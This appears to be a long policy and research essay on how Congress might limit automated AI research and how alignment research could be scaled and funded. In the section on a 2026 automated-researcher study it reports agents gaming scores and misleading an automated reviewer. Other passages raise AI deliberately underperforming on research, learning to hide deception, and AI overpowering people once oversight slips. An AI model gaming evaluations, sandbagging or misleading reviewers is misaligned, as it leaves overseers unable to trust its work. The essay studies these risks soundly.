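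Trump will be president throughout the new Congress, which runs from January 2027 to January 2029. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he later said AI executives would be "policing each other". In November he talked about joint guardrails with China, so there is some chance he would sign a modest law, but he has not endorsed any limit on American companies.

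### Ways around a veto

Congress can attach AI rules to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill or the laws that fund the government. Members of both parties were already trying to use this winter's defence bill to limit chip sales to China, with the support of both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Such bills also attract larger majorities, which can be enough to override a veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. Wiblin would use this route to fund the federal centre for AI standards, which would need far more staff to enforce any of the three designs.

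The Senate also confirms many senior officials. Democrats will have enough votes to reject a nominee on their own, so they could demand commitments on AI in return for their support. But an official cannot enforce a rule that does not exist, and a president can often fill a post temporarily with someone the Senate has not confirmed for it.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Wiblin wants it to ask companies under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and what evidence they have that further recursive self-improvement is safe. The answers would help lawmakers decide how long to make a waiting period or where to set a compute limit. A company could still resist a subpoena, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.

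A joint committee could bring this work together. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for one devoted to automated AI research. The two houses can create it without the president, and it could save months of argument among existing committees over which should write the law. Some people oppose it for the same reason. Lau and colleagues cite a report that several incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House panel on AI to protect their own authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

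### Whether Congress can act in time

Large majorities are possible on subjects close to AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the costs of data centres. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that will investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that frontier AI's dependence on a few chip suppliers gives governments something to control.

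Despite agreement that something should happen, Congress has not agreed on a bill. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several competing proposals, none with enough support to pass. The superintelligence ban had 12 House co-sponsors after the election, all Democrats. If Trahan drops Obernolte to get a stronger bill, she may lose some of the Republicans she would need to override a veto.

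Company lobbying may matter as much as party. Charlie Bullock of the AI law research group LawAI likes much of Amodei's essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October that did none of what the essay proposes. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support it publicly, which would be a good test of Amodei's sincerity.

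Some designs could also take effect faster than others. A waiting period of a fixed number of days, set in the statute, could apply as soon as the law passed. The Sanders-Casar pause could begin just as quickly. Khanna's licences would need a new agency, and the compute limit would need auditors and accounting rules. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a simple temporary pause with almost no preparation by making companies use all their computing power for customers. It could then replace that pause with something more precise.

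Congress will probably pass some chip controls and perhaps incident reporting during 2027. A binding limit on automated research is unlikely that year unless another incident changes Republican votes or Trump's mind. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, even a law passed that December might come too late. If Alexander's slower forecast is right, Congress would have several more chances to pass a limit.

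## Whether alignment research can be scaled up in time

Companies and donors can spend more on alignment research without waiting for Congress, but they have to decide when. The argument for spending most of the money late resembles the argument for a late pause. Researchers would have the worrying systems to study and AI to do much of the work, so each dollar would buy more research. Donors who doubt the danger today would also have seen some of it by then. A foundation that expects a dollar to buy ten times as much research in 2028 has a clear reason to wait.

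Delaying spending on alignment research is a mistake if the important work takes longer than the time left, or if money alone cannot produce the researchers needed once funding becomes available.

### Ord's argument about early and late work

The philosopher Toby Ord considered this problem in a 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the less anyone can tell about it. A person who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may therefore find that companies have built another kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

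Ord also identified work that is worth more the sooner people do it. Correcting a wrong direction saves more effort if it happens early, and training is useful for the rest of a career. Recruits can bring in others, so he thought an hour spent building the field might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that people must finish in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason for starting early, because the examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

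When Ord wrote, the median forecast in a survey of experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He therefore recommended spending about a decade setting directions and building the field, then doing more research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so his schedule now favours research on specific risks. If Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast is right, there is also little time left for recruits to bring in more recruits.

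He later added a point from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that favours starting such research early. If AI becomes dangerous sooner than expected, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra researcher will matter more. Suppose the field will have done 1,000 researcher-years of work if the danger comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to that total. An extra year is then worth ten times as much in the early case. Even if that case has only a 20% chance, it accounts for about 71% of the expected benefit of extra work done now. This fits Ord's argument in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world and that people should jointly plan their work with that uncertainty in mind.

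### Work that may take years

Another objection to late spending is that the last stage may be too short for the work. Researchers at a company close to human-level AI would know far more than they do now, but they might have only weeks to use that knowledge before a less careful rival released its own system. Ten times as many people cannot finish a chain of reasoning ten times as fast. Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a superhuman system to be safe, may take years, and persuading other specialists may take several more. Engineers also need time to build and debug the tools that researchers use to look inside a model. A laboratory that hires in a hurry gets people who know less and need training from its busiest staff.

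Early findings can also influence what companies build. Once one design is nearly finished, a safer alternative has little chance of catching up. Even researchers who have a deceptive model to study might not know how to fix it, and training against the deception could teach the model to hide it better. They might conclude that the whole design was wrong but have no time to start again.

AI labour weakens some of these objections. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher without lowering the quality of any of them, and each copy may reason much faster than a person. But the copies cannot shorten an experiment that needs weeks of machine time, and convincing regulators and rival companies still takes time.

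The value of late research is also a poor reason to hurry towards human-level AI. Researchers will reach the last stage anyway, and arriving sooner leaves them fewer years to prepare. Bostrom's case for speed in Phase 1 is a separate argument, based on the deaths he expects superintelligence to prevent.

### When AI can help but cannot yet take over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks more closely at a plan he defended in an earlier essay, that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. The plan relies on a period in which AI is good enough to contribute a great deal to safety but still too weak to overpower people, given the precautions they have taken. Carlsmith wants people to prolong this period and use much of its AI labour for safety, including alignment research and better ways to measure risk and to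 hold back development when the risk is too high.

The time available for AI to help with safety research depends on how capable AI must be to be very useful for that research, how capable it must be to overpower people, and how fast it moves from the first level to the second. Suppose these levels are 100 and 130 on some index of ability. If AI gains 10 points a year, people have three years. If AI's own research doubles the pace, they have 18 months. Better security could raise the second level to 150, which would give them two and a half years even at the faster pace. Some of the first AI labour should therefore go into security, because it would give all other safety work more time.

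Because AI's abilities are uneven, the period when AI is good at alignment research but not yet dangerous could be shorter than it looks. If AI becomes dangerous at hacking before it becomes good at alignment research, that period might hardly exist. Even an AI that couldn't take over anything could damage the research by deliberately doing some of it badly.

### Who pays for alignment research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the best-known large donor to AI safety. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Coefficient Giving has divided more than $8 billion since 2014 among AI safety, global health, animal welfare and effective altruism, a movement that tries to put donations where they do the most good.

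Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. The project had about £27 million by February 2026, some of it from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". The second category could include alignment research, but no share of the money is guaranteed to go to it.

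Anthropic's stock-market listing could produce far more. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. The table breaks down this estimate and shows the founders' separate promise.

| Source of money | Estimated value | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | First $200 million for research on AI's effect on workers |
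| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Charities that the employees choose |
| Anthropic's additions to those pledges | $53 billion | The same charities |
| Seven co-founders' promise of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not yet specified |

TechCrunch expects employees to favour AI safety and groups linked to effective altruism, but nobody knows how much alignment research will receive. One percent of the $156 billion in the first three rows would be $1.56 billion, roughly 40 times the Alignment Project's budget.

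Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. The founders made their promises voluntarily and can withdraw them, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. By 24 November the shares had fallen below their listing price of $83, which would make the fund's 850 million shares worth less than $71 billion.

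Funding on this scale is arriving late, as supporters of late spending predicted, because AI developers' shares could only become valuable after AI did. But the money could disappear in the crash that some campaigners are waiting for. The funding also creates a conflict of interest, since many donors' fortunes depend on Anthropic, and a research group that relies on those donors may hesitate to publish results that would hurt the company.

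Donors also need organisations that can use the money well. KSL describes how GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, then arranged a supply of phones before the expected donations arrived. Alignment research needs experienced supervisors, and training them takes much longer than obtaining phones. Stephen McAleese's 2025 survey of the field estimated that it had about 600 full-time technical researchers.

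Companies can reassign existing staff. Anthropic, which now has 5,300 employees, moved some of its product engineers to fixing security holes during its summer pause, but that work is much closer to a product engineer's usual job than alignment research is.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI tried to scale up alignment research in July 2023 by creating a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to find a way of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

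Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research teams.

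OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its alignment team was smaller than it sounded. The promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI has added a great deal since. If a company's computing power triples every year, it grows 81-fold in four years, and 20% of the original amount becomes about 0.25% of the total. OpenAI did not explain whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it at the end, so outsiders could not easily tell when OpenAI had fallen behind.

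Supporters of late spending could reply that the danger was less visible in 2023 and that companies will try harder once it is obvious. OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 partly supports this, since it gave up computing power for wider monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. But monitoring addressed a failure that had just embarrassed the company and stood in the way of its next release. Alignment research for a future system has no such deadline, and its researchers compete for chips with teams whose products bring in money now. A new pledge would be easier to believe if it committed a share of current computing power each quarter and was checked by an outside auditor. The AI Futures Project's proposed law would require both a minimum share and auditors.

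### Ten failures that AI researchers could fix

The automated researcher that OpenAI's team had hoped to build now exists in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study done largely at Anthropic, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small, openly available models. The faults included flattery, deception, seeking power, making up facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

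Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

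The score measured how far training had closed the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined them with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. With two tests, a method that closed 64% of the gap on one and 36% on the other would score 48%. If it closed none of the gap on one of them, it would score zero. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

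For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains largely held in longer simulated conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working that long cost about $128, plus the chips. A human researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a person's idea made no measurable difference.

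Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not improve it after seeing the result. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. People might have done much better with even ten rounds. The more important finding for scaling is that agents can cheaply search for fixes to faults that people already know how to measure.

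Another experiment came closer to the work companies would want to automate. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches over about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered the same ten faults, so the result does not show that Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's alignment work overall.

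Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some copied the format of a test into their training data, and eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the winning methods came from a detected case of cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

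### Two research papers that human experts rejected

Most alignment research has no test that gives a score in half an hour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question, close to alignment, was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was trained on. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

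Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for chips. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the specialists Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, as nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

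The authors still rejected both papers, giving one a score of two out of six and the other a score of one. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas but dropped their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They then presented weak negative results as findings. One author, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

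AI reviewers had noticed many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, yet the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to different ones. But both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in Anthropic's study, so the difference in results is due more to the task than to the model. When a program can score each attempt, an agent can improve by trying 150 things. Without such a score, the agent has to decide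 which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an approach, and it decided badly in these cases.

Companies have since released stronger models, so these particular failures may not last. AI's sharp progress in mathematics this autumn shows how quickly it can improve, although computers cannot yet check whether an alignment plan will work on a more capable model the way they can check many proofs.

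### Who checks the research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail if the AI sabotages the research, or if nobody finds a solution. In the second case people would at least know they had failed and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a third possibility, in which the AI is honest and the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A company would then release the next model, wrongly believing it was safe.

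A safety case could easily rest on flawed AI-produced results even if reviewers catch most of the flawed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI-produced results contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers catch 90% of the flawed results and pass every sound one. About 9% of the results that pass are still flawed. If a safety case relies on ten of them, the chance that all ten are sound is about 39%.

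A second review that catches 90% of the remaining flaws would raise that chance to about 91%, but if the second reviewer misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at 39%. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code before each run and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. Using one model for all three tasks was a reasonable shortcut in an experiment on small models, where a separate test could expose a bad method. It would be much riskier if the model were helping to align a stronger successor and nobody had a reliable test.

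People can test reviewers by planting errors in finished research and counting how many the reviewers find. They can also compare reviewers from different developers, whose models may have different weaknesses. Chen and colleagues suggest also using AI labour to turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test that a model will struggle to recognise as a test. Each such test would turn a problem that agents work on badly into one they work on well, though it would not cover faults that nobody had seen.

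### What ten times the money would buy

Suppose donors multiply the alignment field's budget by ten when it has 1,000 trained researchers. If training one newcomer takes two experienced people a year, the field will have 1,500 researchers at the end of that year, however much money remains. Higher salaries would attract some experienced people from other jobs, but would also move researchers from one alignment group to another.

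A company can increase its AI labour much faster than its human staff. If it raises alignment's share of its research computing power from 5% to 20%, it can run four times as many AI researchers on alignment the same day. The computing power left for everything else falls from 95% to 80%, a cut of about 16%. Few other decisions could increase safety research so much while taking so little from the company's other work.

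Human review may limit how much a company benefits from giving its AI researchers more computing power. Suppose they complete 200 alignment projects a month, and the company has 100 people who can each check four properly in that time. With four times the computing power, the AI researchers complete 800 projects, but people can check only 400, so checked research doubles instead of quadrupling. If the company also adds 50 more reviewers, its reviewers can check 600 projects, and checked research triples.

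| | Projects completed | Projects people can check | Checked projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Four times the computing power | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Four times the computing power and 50% more reviewers | 800 | 600 | 600 |

Donors who plan to pay for AI labour later therefore have a reason to pay to train reviewers now, since each extra one will make that labour more useful. Good automated tests would also help, by letting one person check more projects.

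Companies also have to apply the research to the models they run. More alignment research would not have corrected OpenAI's failure to monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Some safety researchers think companies could use cheap measures they already know about to remove much of the risk from AI near human level, though probably not the risk from superintelligence.

A newcomer who starts training in January 2027 would be ready to review research in early 2028. That is in good time if Alexander is right about AI progress, but probably too late if Lifland and colleagues are. The quickest alternative is to use the companies' own capabilities staff, who already know how to judge a machine-learning experiment. A company could transfer 50 of them within weeks, which would slightly slow its work on more capable models.
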